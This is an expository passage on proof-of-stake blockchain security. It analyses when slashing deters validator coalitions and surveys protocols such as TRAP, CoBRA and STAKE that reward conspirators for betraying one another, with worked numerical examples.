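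These results explain several features of Ethereum. When it switched from mining to deposits in September 2022, it also added a voting procedure that makes blocks final, and neither change would have been enough alone. It also charges validators who appear inactive, which helps enforce the assumption that honest depositors stay online. But the guarantee covers only conflicting records. If attackers halt the system, nobody can prove they were silent on purpose.

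It also assumes that honest validators will carry out the confiscation. Clement and colleagues found that selfish players abandon Dolev and Strong's original protocol if sending messages uses any of their resources. Budish and colleagues use a version of that protocol but do not address why the remaining validators would run it.

### When the accused process the evidence

In most proof-of-stake systems, confiscation happens through a transaction. Someone submits two conflicting signatures from the same validator, and the penalty takes effect once the validators confirm a block containing them. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) consider the case where the validators who must confirm that block are the ones who signed the conflicting messages.

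The usual argument for slashing is that attackers cannot safely find accomplices. A validator would have to sign conflicting blocks before seeing who followed, and her signatures would be evidence against her. Chung and Liu-Zhang reply that validators can find out who would join before they sign. A validator can say she is willing to attack without signing two blocks, and she can make her participation conditional on enough others joining.

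The monopoly threshold is the share of voting power with which a coalition can both confirm conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the record. If too few validators are willing to join a coalition of that size, nobody signs anything punishable. A coalition that reaches the threshold can keep the evidence out of the record until its members have recovered their deposits.

Let ε be what a successful attack is worth to each member. If the other willing validators follow this plan, a validator's payoffs are as follows.

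| | Joins | Stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Too few are willing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Enough are willing** | ε | 0 |

The deposit does not appear in the table because nobody loses it in any of the four cases. Joining is an ex post equilibrium because it is a willing validator's best choice however many others turn out to be willing, as long as those others also follow the plan. The result holds even if ε is one dollar and each deposit is a million dollars.

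If no single validator has a monopoly, everyone staying honest is also an equilibrium, because a validator who volunteers alone gains nothing. The theorem therefore shows that large deposits fail to eliminate a bad equilibrium, not that an attack will occur. Punishing disagreement similarly failed to eliminate shared lies in Carroll's reporting scheme.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised. The coalition needs more voting power than it would need to create conflicting records. In the 100-validator example, 34 double-signers may be enough to create conflicting records if the network is divided, while 67 could confirm anything without honest votes. The model also assumes that transactions are free and that the coalition completes every step on time. Slashing still gives operators a reason to avoid careless mistakes, such as running two copies of their software with the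 same key.

They also leave out any fall in the token's price. Suppose a successful attack would reduce the value of a validator's tokens by $50,000. If her participation were decisive, she would refuse any share of the loot below $50,000, so the result would no longer hold for every positive ε. But a small validator, like Newman's miners, would usually expect her choice to make little difference to whether the attack succeeds.

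### Who is outside the coalition?

Kannan and Deb concluded that an attack costs at least a third of all deposits, while Chung and Liu-Zhang describe one that costs none. The two papers differ on who processes the evidence of an attack. Kannan and Deb assume that it goes to a "canonical fork", a version of the record that everyone recognises, and that the penalty takes effect there. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's model, the penalty takes effect only if validators confirm it, and the attacking coalition controls what the validators confirm.

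Kannan and Deb's assumption is demanding even for a small coalition. If 34 of the 100 validators refuse to vote, the other 66 are one vote short of confirming the block that would punish the 34. The honest validators then need a separate recovery procedure, which Budish and colleagues provide for coalitions below two-thirds. Kannan and Deb's figure seems right if there is such a procedure, a known limit on delays, and obedient validators to run the procedure. But they assume that every validator is rational and none is altruistic, so their model doesn't guarantee that enough validators will stay outside the coalition.

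The difficulty disappears if the enforcer is independent of the people it penalises. Kannan and Deb discuss EigenLayer, a system in which people use coins deposited on Ethereum to guarantee their work for other services. An attack on one of those services would probably not affect the price of Ethereum's coins, so the threat of a price collapse would deter nobody. But Ethereum can confiscate the deposits on proof of misbehaviour, even if one person runs the whole service, because running the service gives no control over Ethereum.

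Ethereum has no larger blockchain above it, so if its validators formed a coalition with a monopoly, its users would have to punish them from outside by agreeing on a new version of the record or by going to court. Chung and Liu-Zhang call this social slashing and exclude it from their results, though they note that it may be the only effective remedy after such an attack. Kannan and Deb also rely on it when validators censor transactions, because no program can prove the censorship.

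### Paying conspirators to betray one another

A designer can also look for enforcers inside the coalition. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) illustrates this with a variation on the Byzantine generals. Traitors have offered a bribe to a general who cares only about money. The loyal generals offer a larger reward for proof of the plot, funded by confiscating the traitors' property. The general will accept only if the traitors cannot anticipate the betrayal and claim the reward first.

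TRAP therefore adds a stage between a provisional decision and the final one. Every validator submits a sealed message, which may contain evidence against the coalition, and opens it only after the others have committed to theirs. If enough conspirators have submitted evidence, the attack fails. One of them, chosen at random, receives the reward, and all the other exposed conspirators lose their deposits.

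Suppose 20 of 100 validators are faulty and 26 are rational. The faulty validators leave the entire $1 billion loot to the rational ones, who each expect about $38.5 million. To create conflicting records, the coalition splits the 54 honest validators into two groups of 27. Each group needs 67 votes and gets 73 with the 46 conspirators, so the attack fails if seven conspirators withhold their support.

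Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's formula then gives a deposit of about $10 million from each validator and a reward 33 times as large. If a conspirator knows that six others will betray the plot and she does too, she has a one-in-seven chance of winning $330 million and a six-in-seven chance of losing $10 million. Her expected gain is $38.6 million, slightly more than her share of the loot. If nobody else betrayed the plot, her own betrayal would not stop it.

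With n validators, of whom k are rational and t faulty, TRAP is (k,t)-robust, apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, if

n > 3k/2 + 3t and n > 2(k + t)

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that when message delays have no known limit, no protocol can withstand a coalition of a third or more of the participants without some reward for betrayal. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) shows that crashes are enough to cause a similar problem, since a protocol for five computers that survives two crashes cannot also withstand one rational player unless it rewards betrayal.

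TRAP handles a single decision, but a blockchain makes many in sequence. In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025) object that attackers who can try repeatedly may accumulate unlimited gains, so no fixed deposit is large enough. They prove that faulty and rational validators together must make up less than a third of all validators in a broad class of voting protocols if message delays have no known limit.

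Their own protocol assumes a known time limit and does not pay for betrayal. It caps the value of payments that validators can finalise within that time, so attackers can never steal more than the deposits they forfeit. Users can accept a block immediately if more than five-sixths of the validators support it. With 100 validators, two conflicting blocks with 84 votes each would require at least 68 validators to sign both, but the model allows at most 66 faulty and rational validators in total. On Ethereum and Cosmos, participation exceeded five-sixths in over 99% of the blocks that Avarikioti and colleagues examined.

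In *STAKE*, Naderi and Gramoli (2026) return to the idea of paying for betrayal and extend it to repeated decisions. They divide the confiscated deposits among all the betrayers instead of choosing one winner. The betrayers get their own deposits back later and sit out for a while, so they cannot immediately join another attack. The table gives the largest number of rational colluders each protocol can withstand among 100 validators.

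| Faulty validators | Ordinary one-third limit | TRAP | CoBRA or STAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 39 | 56 |
| 20 | 13 | 26 | 46 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

STAKE assumes that attackers rarely manage to cut one part of the network off from another. This assumption lets it work with only 34 honest validators and no known limit on delays without contradicting Avarikioti and colleagues' proof. Creating two conflicting records takes two successful attempts, so if each succeeds with probability p, a validator with ℓ to spend could expect to steal roughly p²ℓ. Her deposit must therefore be more than p²ℓ when bribery is possible.

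With p at 0.1, a deposit of $10 is enough for someone with $1,000 to spend. With p at 0.001 and no bribery, Naderi and Gramoli calculate that $500 is enough for a billion dollars. These figures depend heavily on p, which Naderi and Gramoli assume rather than measure. In the story of East, Centre and West, the attacker could delay messages at will, so p would be 1 and, by the formula, the deposit would have to be as large as the validator's spendable balance.

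*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to cryptography, including secret sharing. In its protocols, a colluder can publish a cryptographic proof that exposes her partners.

Conspirators can respond with deposits of their own. Chung and Liu-Zhang consider a coalition in which each member puts up a deposit, and all members forfeit their deposits if the blockchain confiscates any member's stake. If a member's deposit is at least as large as the total reward she could collect by informing on others, she gains nothing by betraying the coalition, and joining the attack is again an equilibrium.

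If informers receive half of each confiscated $1 million deposit, one validator among 100 could collect up to $49.5 million by informing on the other 99, so each conspirator would have to put up that much. Conspirators get the money back if everyone stays loyal, and the model includes no cost for tying it up, but each of them must have it in the first place.

TRAP's calculations leave out private arrangements of this kind, and the gain from informing can be small. In the example with $1 billion of loot, the seventh betrayer gains only about $0.1 million by informing, so a $1 million side deposit would be enough to stop her. If the protocol doubled its own deposits to $20 million, informing would be worth about $77 million to her, and the side deposit would have to be about $39 million to stop her.
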